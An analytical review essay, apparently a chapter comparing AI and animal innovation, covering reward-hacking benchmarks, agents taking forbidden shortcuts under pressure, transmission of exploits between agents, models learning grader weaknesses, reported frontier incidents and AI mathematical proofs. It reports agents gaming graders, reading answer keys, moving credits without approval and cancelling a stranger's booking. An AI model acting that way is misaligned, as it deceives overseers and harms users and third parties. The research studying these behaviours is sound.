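Researchers disagree about what a model must know before it can learn to combine skills. One experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning worked well if the model had already seen examples with two linked problems. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with what Yuan's team found.

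The rewriting model also needed experience with sequences of steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) warns that practising skills separately may not be enough, and finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Wang's models learned to solve longer problems after training only on single operations, but those problems repeated one kind of operation, and combining different skills may be harder.

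*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has three kinds of mathematics test, based on Boden's ideas about creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems. Compositional problems require a model to combine two skills it has practised separately. Transformative problems look familiar but need a different approach.

For example, a model might practise working through cases to count the words it can make from a limited supply of letters. In the transformative version, the words have *n* letters, and there are *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c*. Listing the cases soon becomes laborious, and it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat a single letter *n* times. For five-letter words, the answer is 243 − 3 = 240.

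Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems improved a 7-billion-parameter model on many exploratory tests. On one type of logic puzzle, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had trained on and by 53 points on harder puzzles. It also became much better at the separate skills in the compositional tests, but usually failed to combine them. Its accuracy stayed near zero on most transformative tests. The base model had done unusually well on one of these, which involved matrices, but training made the model worse at it.

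DELTA, the set of programming tests that includes Manufactoria, gave a better result for composition. Models learned to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. Some training problems had a rotating container and others a rotating object, and the test combined the two. Models often solved the combined problems, but less often as the problems became more complex. They did poorly on transformative problems, such as those with special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

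The two sets of tests may disagree because they require different kinds of combination. A program can often handle two kinds of rotation in separate pieces of code, whereas OMEGA excludes problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after another. Both studies trained small models released in 2024 or 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The scores are more useful for comparing how the same model handles different types of novelty.

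The transformative tests also measure only whether a new approach arises from practising a familiar one. The models trained on problems that rewarded the familiar approach, then faced problems that required a different one, with no reward for switching. A model that fails these tests might still learn the new approach if some of its attempts at the transformative problems succeeded and earned rewards.

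Manufactoria comes closer to that situation, because the model trained on puzzles it could not solve at first. By the end, it had a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 128 attempts, in a programming language that nobody had used before. But these puzzles require a machine that recognises a given sequence of colours, and recognising sequences is a familiar problem in computer science. The model may have implemented a known idea using unfamiliar components, which would make its method new to the programming language but still a recombination.

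## Tests that offer language-model agents an unintended route

Users usually approve of only some of the ways an AI agent could finish a job. To measure how often agents use the others, researchers set a task with an official route and plant an alternative that breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the task. Because they know where the planted route is, a program can check whether an agent took it, which is more reliable than guessing the agent's intent from a transcript. The design resembles a puzzle box with several openings, except that a bird can use any of the openings without breaking a rule.

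Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven tasks of this kind, including the one in which an agent could submit a computing job through a privileged account. In another, a team is short of credits for its cloud services, which will soon slow down. The agent can scale the services and request an extension. It can also transfer credits from another team, but the rules require the finance department to approve the transfer.

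Every task has eight variants. Ten models attempted each variant of each task three times, which makes 1,680 runs in all and 210 for each variant. The reported total and the differences between variants give these counts:

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 |
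| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical success, described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the rules allowed it. In the five variants that clearly prohibited the shortcut, agents took it in 54 of 1,050 runs, 37 of them in the variant where the official route was blocked. When the official route was open, agents took the clearly prohibited shortcut in 2% of runs.

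Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Describing success as critical made no difference. Usefulness mattered, since agents took an allowed shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't.

The models varied widely around the average. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the cases, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different total.

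Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases with the help of language models and found good evidence of a shortcut in 83. In two of the other three, the checking program had apparently misclassified reading a file as changing it. Agents tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 cases, much as Betty the crow usually tried the straight wire before bending it. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a similar order in other agent tests, with exploits coming partway through a run, after legitimate work. Someone who checked only the starting conditions and the final answer would miss these exploits.

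Agents in the same position sometimes acted differently. In the credits task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both tried the permitted measures and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

A small follow-up tested whether the blocked route made shortcuts inevitable for the two Gemini models. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took one in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: letting the agents finish the task by reporting the obstacle, giving them a general reminder of the rules, or stating the specific rule. Shortcuts therefore depended both on whether the agents had another way to finish and on what they were told about the rules.

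### Harder games

Blocking a route is an extreme way to create need. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) increased need gradually by making games harder. The games, released as Hack-Verifiable TextArena, are text-based and also give the agent access to some files. Depending on the game, a file may contain the answer or reveal a flaw in the game's code. A program records a hack when the agent opens the answer file or uses the flaw.

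The researchers tested five models on three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, they cut the number of allowed guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, they increased the number of disks from three to seven, and in a sliding-tile puzzle they shuffled the tiles more thoroughly. For most models and puzzles, hacking became steadily more common as the puzzle got harder.

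The programming tasks in ImpossibleBench, another set of tests, have no legitimate solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating (*Truthgate*, 2026). Leading models often passed. But a model that cheats on an impossible task may still work honestly on a difficult one, so the graded puzzles are more informative about ordinary use.

Roth and colleagues also gave three of the models ten games of Wordle in a row and let them remember earlier games. The first hack often came only after several games, including both wins and losses. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again.

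A simpler explanation for the hacking that the researchers call "addictive" is that an agent knows where to look once it has found the answer file. A run of ten games with eight hacks may therefore contain only one discovery. Moving the file between games would help to show whether the agent had remembered a location or had become more inclined to look for answers in general.

### Threats, promises and urgency

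In the same three puzzles, Roth and colleagues varied what the prompt said about winning. Some agents were given only the goal of winning. Others were told they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and a third group was told that another model would replace them if they failed. These changes had little effect on hacking, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked slightly less when the prompt was more threatening. Instructions against cheating reduced hacking in all five models, but some continued to hack even when the prompt explicitly forbade it.

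Together with the workplace tasks, this suggests that the agent's options matter more than how strongly the user stresses success. However, both studies varied the stakes and the need for a workaround separately, so neither tested critical stakes with a blocked route. In the workplace tasks, success was critical only when the official route was open. Agents completed 98.9% of valid runs in the variants with an open route, so they had little reason to break a rule, however important the job was.

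Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose that urgency multiplies need. In simplified form, their model is

pressure = (work still required / resources left) × urgency.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule when pressure exceeds 3. If it needs 5 more steps and has 50 left, doubling the urgency from 1 to 2 raises the pressure from 0.1 to 0.2, and the agent still follows the rule. If it needs 40 steps and has 20 left, doubling the urgency raises the pressure from 2 to 4, and the agent breaks the rule. Jiang and colleagues intend the formula as a conceptual model, so this example only illustrates how stakes could seem irrelevant in one test and decisive in another.

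An earlier study, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026), provides some evidence for such an interaction. It describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. After several searches, the agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the prompt stressed urgency, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it met the same obstacle and replied that no permitted route was available.

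This is a single case. In Jiang and Tang's larger experiment, GPT-4o satisfied 71% of its constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. But the high-pressure tasks also set the user's goal against the rules, so the averages don't isolate the effect of urgent wording. GPT-4o is much older than the models in the workplace tasks, and the effect of urgency on a current agent with a blocked route is still an open question.

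### Need in agents and hunger in animals

These results only loosely resemble the necessity hypothesis, that animals innovate more when resources are scarce. Hunger changes a bird's state but not the box it has to open, whereas blocking a route changes the task itself. The closer match in animal research is locking an opening that the animal has already learned to use.

A threat in a prompt is also a poor substitute for hunger, because losing a game of Wordle does not lead to the model's replacement. The threat reaches the model only as text, so its effect depends on how training has taught the model to respond to such text. The model might work more carefully, or it might take the threat as a sign that it is being tested.

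Greater motivation could also have helped the birds more than the agents. About a third of the great tits never solved an opening, while the agents in the workplace tasks nearly always finished the job when the official route was open. A fairer comparison would use tasks that agents often fail because they give up too early, and would count any new solution, including legitimate ones.

### Differences between models and training methods

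Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on 21 games and found that the average rate of hacking ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also differed by type of hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a planted answer in 1.8% of its sets of games but used a flaw in the code in 36%, so a model's behaviour with one kind of shortcut is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour with another.

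In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared 13 models on longer tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The tests had weaknesses common in tests of agents, such as grading files that the agent can read, rather than specially planted ones. An honest solution was always available. In one task, extracting records from a large log honestly took about eight actions. One agent found a file where the grader had stored the answers and copied them in two actions.

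The rate of exploitation ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Ability does not explain the range, since OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed similar shares of tasks (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 exploited a weakness in 11.8% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none.

Training is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture and pre-training, but R1-Zero was then trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating examples. V3 exploited weaknesses in only 0.6% of its runs, and the gap between the two models appeared in all four families of tasks.

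This comparison is better than most because the two models have so much in common, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 may have learned from its examples to follow a user's intentions, and R1-Zero had no such training. The difference could come from what R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning, from its lack of that other training, or from both. The Claude models with no exploits had also gone through reinforcement learning as part of a broader training programme, so the method does not always produce a high rate of exploits.

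As in the word games, models exploited weaknesses more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but left the same shortcuts available. A typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be convincing by itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight models and twenty programming tasks, with more of the models tending to try to cheat on harder tasks.

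Most agents could probably have completed the tasks without the shortcuts. When Thaman protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, the rate of exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Many exploits therefore only saved effort. In the blocked workplace tasks, by contrast, an agent that followed the rules had to stop short of its goal.

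Rates from different tests are not comparable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of their assessments of the agents' final solutions. The rate in the workplace tasks was 5.1% of runs with shortcuts. Within BAITBENCH, the figure ranged from 16.3% for one kind of task to 82.5% for another. Each percentage describes particular models facing a particular shortcut and is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

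### Exploits learned from documents and other agents

An agent that takes a planted route may have learned about such routes long before the test. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* by training four models on synthetic documents that described weaknesses in a program for testing code. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models to write code that passed this program's tests. The prompt in this second stage did not mention reward hacking.

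All four models learned to make the program report success for code that did not solve the problem. The researchers counted code as a hack only if it contained one of three known exploits, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter evaluation. The models had learned about the exploits from the documents, and reinforcement learning made the models use them.

Hu and colleagues then gave other agents, which had not gone through this training, examples of successful code from one of two trained source models. Each agent then wrote code for a new problem. Because the examples solved different problems, the agent could copy the method but not the answer. With examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks for 51.5% of problems after seeing three examples and 84.9% after ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Almost no hacking carried over from source models that had only read the documents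 or had only gone through reinforcement learning.

Failure made agents more likely to copy exploits. When GPT-5.5 failed the tests at first, it received the error messages and could try again. In these cases, it eventually produced a hack about 15% of the time after seeing three examples and about 25% after seeing ten. Exploits also spread without any code being shared. When a source model wrote a plan and another agent implemented it, the second agent sometimes built the exploit described in the plan.

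Hacks can continue to spread after the original source has gone, because each agent's successful code can become an example for the next. Hu and colleagues work out when this should happen. Suppose an agent sees *k* examples. Let *θ* be its chance of producing a hack if exactly one of the examples contains one, and let *u* be its chance of solving the problem when none of them does. While hacks are rare, their share of the successful code changes at each step by a factor of about

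R = *kθ*/*u*.

With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and a 40% chance of an ordinary solution, R is 5 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.25, so the share of hacks grows by a quarter at each step. If the chance of an ordinary solution is 80%, R falls to 0.625 and the hacks die out, because ordinary solutions outnumber them among the examples. This is another reason to expect more hacking on hard problems, even if difficulty doesn't affect how readily an agent copies.

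The experiments broadly fit this account. Across all the problems, honest solutions tended to dilute the hacks, but hacks persisted in several chains on problems that an agent normally solved no more than half the time. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, one exploit became more common from step to step, and the code comments contained more frequent and more persuasive justifications for it.

An agent that picked up an exploit from another agent has not innovated under the definition that excludes copying. A developer who sees several agents adopt the same exploit should therefore check what they have shared before concluding that each invented it.

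### What a model learns about its grader

Other models have found exploits that neither the prompt nor specially written documents described. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems, using a grader with three known weaknesses. The models saw only the problems, and their reward was the share of the grader's tests that their code passed. The researchers used a complete set of tests to measure whether the code worked.

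At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the main model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its problem, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Other language models scored the answers. The model crossed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader's decision at about step 47, and for explaining an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which they defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164.

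The answers helped to predict how often the model would hack later. Among versions of the model that were hacking in fewer than 5% of attempts, those that scored low on all three abilities together reached a rate of about 5% after another 20 steps, while those that scored high reached 37%. Their current hacking rates would not have distinguished the two groups. This is one of the few results in which researchers could predict a strategy before it became common.

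However, the model could use an exploit before understanding it. In an example from step 40, it wrote code that passed the grader without solving the problem, and its reasoning treated the code as correct. By step 140, it was using the same trick and acknowledging that the code was wrong. It may have found the exploit by chance and only later worked out why it worked, which is closer to tool discovery than to tool innovation as Collis and colleagues define them. The order that Beigi and colleagues report therefore applies to frequent hacking, and occasional hacks can come earlier.

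The questions also gave the model some help, because the programs it assessed included finished exploits. Recognising why a program fools a grader is easier than inventing one that does. A high score shows that the model can understand an exploit when it sees one, but cannot show what others it might invent.

Removing the reward for hacking did not remove this understanding. After about 180 steps, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Its rate of hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but its scores on the questions hardly changed. When they brought back the weak grader, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

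This result seems to conflict with the finding that models trained only by reinforcement passed on almost no hacks. Hu and colleagues rewarded code only when it passed all the tests, while Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit, which may have made exploits easier to find. Both groups started with models already trained on a great deal of text about programming, possibly including descriptions of these weaknesses. Sampling the original models thousands of times would show how often they used the exploits before this training.

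### Willingness and invention

A planted route measures an agent's willingness to leave the approved one, meaning only how readily it does so when an alternative is available. It does not measure the power to invent an alternative, because the designers have already invented it. The agent may still have to find the route, and the two parts combine as

P(takes the route) = P(finds it) × P(takes it, having found it).

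If an agent uses the unintended route 5% of the time, it could be rarely noticing the route but always using it when it does, or noticing it half the time and using it in one out of ten of those cases. The first agent would become much more likely to take shortcuts if it got better at searching, while the second might hardly change.

Roth and colleagues separated these possibilities to some extent by varying how hard it was to find the file containing the answer to Wordle. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and lay among many others. Models hacked less as the answer became harder to find. Two of them opened the file every time the prompt gave its location and never otherwise, so at the other levels they probably failed to look for it rather than refused to cheat. But an agent that reads about a file in its instructions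 may also take this as permission to open it.

Exploration creates a similar ambiguity. Roth and colleagues point out that an agent might open a file out of curiosity, and the Wordle prompt in their main comparison did not forbid this. In some of their transcripts, models acknowledge that they are cheating, and repeated use of the same hack is unlikely to be an accident. A single opened file is much weaker evidence of deliberate cheating. In an animal study, the equivalent act would count as exploratory diversity.

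*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 practical computing tasks instead of games. These tasks are more realistic, but the main limit remains because the designers still plant the routes they count. Thaman's tests come closer to measuring discovery because their weaknesses are ordinary ones, but the program that classifies the runs can detect only the kinds of exploit its rules cover.

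Agents find routes that nobody planted. *Incident-Arena* (2026) mentions an agent that used an unintended flaw in an earlier version of its test environment. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained stored the tests' expected answers in their code, a familiar trick that was not among the three exploits under study. This code could pass even the stricter evaluation, so the researchers' definition did not count it as a hack. Such a count is most likely to miss new strategies, which people may discover only by reading the transcript or after an incident outside a staged test.

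## Cases reported from frontier models

Companies and public institutes sometimes publish accounts of a model doing something its operators did not expect. These accounts resemble the short notes on odd bird behaviour that Lefebvre collected. The behaviour arose during real work, or in a test where nobody had planted a shortcut, so a case can reveal a strategy that no experimenter would have thought of. But outsiders rarely know what the model learned in training, and publishers choose which cases to report.

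Even very unlikely behaviour will appear given enough runs, so one published case shows that a model can produce a strategy, but not how often it does. Ornithologists can at least divide their counts of innovations by the number of articles about each species. For most AI cases, nobody outside the company knows how many runs did not produce the behaviour.

An account is most useful if a reader can tell from it what the goal was, whether anything blocked the usual way of reaching it, which known skills the model combined, and what baseline the strategy was new against, but few accounts make all four clear.

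### A change to an airline booking

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a case from τ²-bench, a test in which a model plays a customer-service agent and has to follow the company's policy. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than he had booked, but the airline does not allow flight changes on those tickets. The test's designers expected the model to refuse.

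In its written reasoning, the model first ruled out changing the flights directly. It then noticed that the policy lets even basic economy passengers change cabin. Passengers in ordinary economy may change their flights, so the customer could pay for an upgrade and then change his flights. The test scored this solution as a failure because the designers had not foreseen it.

The policy blocked the direct route to what the customer wanted, but the model could have refused the request and still been marked correct. Instead, it combined two operations that the policy describes separately. The upgrade was useful mainly because it made the flight change permissible. Epstein's pigeons may have discovered each step only after completing the previous one, whereas the model wrote down the whole sequence before acting. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens inside a network, but this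 plan was not a rationalization made up afterwards, because it came before the action.

The solution was new to the people who designed the test, but it is much harder to tell whether it was new to the model, because only Anthropic could check whether training had rewarded similar sequences of actions, and travellers may have been recommending the same trick online for years.

The announcement also doesn't report how often the model found this route. Anthropic averaged its test results over five trials. If the model had found the route in one of the five, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Because the announcement was for a product launch, Anthropic also had an incentive to choose its most impressive example.

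Anthropic adds that in other contexts, a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking. Whether it does depends on the constraint's purpose. Here the customer pays more for a ticket that allows changes, so the airline keeps what the rule seems meant to protect. If the agent had then moved him back to basic economy and refunded the difference, the same kind of reasoning would have defeated the rule's purpose.

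A test that accepts only the expected answer records an unexpected solution as an error, so an evaluator who wants to count innovations should read the transcripts of failed tasks as well as successful ones.

### A test that the model recognised

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results for two arrangements. In one, a single agent could use up to 10 million tokens. In the other, a coordinating agent with no tools of its own delegated the work to other agents, which could search, open web pages and run code.

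Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Anthropic's own figures better show how much such behaviour affected the results.

In March 2026, a month after it first published the system card, Anthropic ran an improved detector over the transcripts. The detector flagged 11 unintended solutions from the group of agents. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and ran those 11 problems again, and the agents got eight right. The agents could therefore solve most of these problems without the leaks, which mainly saved effort. They may have needed the leaked answers for the other three, although a second run can also fail by chance.

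The 11 cases make up less than 1% of the questions. They may not all resemble the one in the OECD's entry, because an agent can come across a leaked answer without realising that it is taking a test. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions, which is too small to have raised suspicion.

The agents' persistence probably contributed. On very hard questions, the single agent did much better when Anthropic raised its limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million. An agent that searches for that long has more chances to find the answer, and also to run into a page about the test. The new detector flagged more cases for the group of agents, which had more searchers, than the three it added for the best single-agent run. The two counts may not be comparable, since Anthropic describes the three as additional to earlier findings.

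Looking up the answer key is not a new way to pass a test, and models in the staged tests readily opened answer files that researchers had planted. Here the agent also had to infer that it was taking a test. Even that inference may have depended on something it had read, since the paper that introduced BrowseComp appeared in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 trained on public web pages up to May 2025.

The system card calls the detector a tool for finding cheating but describes what the detector found as "unintended solutions". The second term is safer because a solution can surprise the designers without breaking any instruction, and the count alone doesn't show which of the 11 broke one.

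### Incidents in the summer of 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 drew far more attention. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that agents OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company's systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute.

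The institute's figures are unusual because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. But 17 of the 19 actions came from one of the seven models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so an average over all the runs would not describe any model well.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises that people chose to build agents that find software exploits and to put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, emphasises that agents from several developers repeatedly chose useful routes that nobody had authorised.

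Mitchell and Hobbhahn could both be right. Mitchell's point explains why the agents had the skills and the opportunity, while Hobbhahn's concerns their willingness to go beyond what they were asked to do. Some agents in the institute's tests exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended, so a blocked route is not the whole explanation. The institute's report mentions "novel" behaviours. The word is reasonable if it means that the institute had not seen them from agents before, but showing that the tactics were new to people who work in computer security would require a separate comparison.

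Axios also describes a much smaller case from ordinary use. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. The goal was harmless, and the ordinary way to reach it was to wait. Cancelling a booking is a routine action for an assistant, and only its use on someone else's booking was unexpected.

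### What mathematicians find in the proofs

Novelty is easier to judge in mathematics. A proof sets out every step, the published record goes back centuries, and specialists know which methods their colleagues have tried. Many recent AI proofs also come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. A proof of an open problem is almost by definition new to the human record, but it may use known methods.

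The best evidence on method comes from OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of more than 370 results it released together in October 2026. The full Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line. The weaker version is that they all lie within some fixed distance of that line, with the distance less than 1/2. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November, AI had proved that none is more than 3/8 away.

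Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist who has studied the proof, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered some of the techniques it uses, so they are well placed to recognise what was borrowed. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. It is also an impressive example of what a large repertoire can do, since the people who knew the ideas had not seen how they fitted together.

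Another proof from the same release, of the Unique Games Conjecture, gave a different first impression. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and that this code was built recursively and was neither of the two she named for comparison. A code in this sense writes out information with so much redundancy that a few random checks can expose an error.

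Of the methods that specialists have commented on, this is the strongest candidate for a new tool. But Moshkovitz was reacting after a few hours with a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She also suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code. A recursive construction applies the same operation repeatedly, so someone reading more closely could find that the code is built from familiar operations. Whether this would make the code less new depends on how much detail the reader uses to describe it, as with the cow that eats an unfamiliar species of grass.

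### A faster Fourier transform

The Fourier transform separates a signal into frequencies. Since 1965 the standard algorithm has needed about N log N operations for N samples. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) are enough and that no method can do better, apart from very small extra factors. The only operations counted are weighted sums of two available values. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

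*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains the ideas behind both halves of the proof. To show that fewer operations are enough, the proof starts with a simpler transform that uses only plus and minus signs, and writes it as a product of many small operations. When a circuit processes many inputs together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial predicts nearly all the results. Its degree grows only with the square root of the number of operations in the product. The circuit can therefore evaluate the polynomial and correct the few wrong positions, which are known in advance, by interpolation.

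The other half shows that no circuit can do much better. It measures a matrix by combining its rank (the number of independent rows) with its number of nonzero entries. A circuit with too few operations would give a matrix that is simple by this measure, and the proof shows that the Fourier transform is not that simple.

The proof uses standard tools, such as polynomials and interpolation, and builds on earlier work. In 2023, for example, Josh Alman and Kevin Rao had already slightly reduced the computation needed for the simpler transform. The combined measure is newer and comes from a companion paper, and the same framework also produced a faster method of matrix multiplication. If no mathematician had used anything like the measure before, it would be a more substantial invention than the circuit. It was also used on two problems, much as the string-rewriting model reused its macros.

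No specialist had published a review of the mathematics by 1 December, so this assessment is based mainly on Maier's description. The Lean version establishes that the argument is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

### Similar proofs, and one that nobody can read

Sometimes even a well-understood proof comes with little comment on its method. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1. If such a polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably from input to input, then at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the proof guarantees an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. One consequence is that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs.

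Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof builds on a series of earlier results. Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for accepting it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*: it has a Lean certificate, and other experts have read and understood it. Neither reason shows whether the method is new. Aaronson doesn't know how much the company's software contributed and how much the model did, so it is unclear how far the proof reflects the model's own repertoire.

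Later in November, Anthropic proved that the permanent of a matrix is fundamentally harder to calculate than its determinant. The problem had been open since the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, from the little he understands so far, the techniques look similar. Both compress the calculation in a highly non-trivial way and finish with diagonalisation, a very old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that had directly targeted a closely related question.

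If two companies' models found similar methods independently, anyone with the right repertoire and enough time to search could probably have found the solution. The case would resemble that of the chimpanzees that all switched from branches to stones after the forest fire. But outsiders can't tell how independent the two efforts were, and a closer reading may reveal larger differences between the proofs.

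The most famous result, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models in November 2026, provides the least evidence about method. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who led the work, had not released a version that people could read. His attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and understanding. That definition is demanding, and the hypothesis is proved whether or not anyone adopts it. However, until somebody extracts the proof's main ideas, nobody can compare them with what mathematicians already knew.

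### Long searches and unusual starting points

Accounts of earlier results in 2026 suggest that models find combinations people have missed partly because their searches are long. Before the full proof, Claude had improved a known limit on the share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 other agents. The number of failures before a success is rarely public. If Claude had been limited to 100 ideas, it might have looked incapable of the result.

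In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points a fixed distance apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the solution was innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks. A person looking for a counterexample would probably have given up on such a tedious path without some sign of success. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can try all known methods and keep going for longer than mathematicians without being overwhelmed. Trying all known methods depends on repertoire and exploration, while keeping going depends on persistence, and the case doesn't show which mattered more.

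Models may also approach a problem differently from people. When an amateur used ChatGPT to solve another old problem, Terence Tao observed that everyone who had worked on it had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. The people's habit looks like the fixation in Duncker's experiment, and the model did not share it. Quanta Magazine describes a similar obstacle in another problem, where AI found an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist.

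Published successes make this advantage look larger than it is. Models presumably have fixed habits too, as their narrower range of ideas after reinforcement learning suggests. When such a habit keeps a model from solving a problem, people seldom report the failure.

### Invention without a forbidden route

A mathematician who asks for a proof will accept any valid one, so a surprising proof is evidence that the model can invent, not that it is willing to use unwanted means. The model also has no reason to withhold a good proof, so success mostly measures whether it can find one. The rates in the staged tests reflected both ability and willingness.

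The one unwanted route in mathematics is to fool the checker, for example by proving a slightly different statement or adding a convenient assumption. Independent checks can rule out much of this. Maier describes how a blogger rebuilt the Lean proof of the Fourier result on a home computer in about four hours. The blogger found no added assumptions and no steps that bypassed the checker, and the software rejected the statement when the blogger deliberately altered it.

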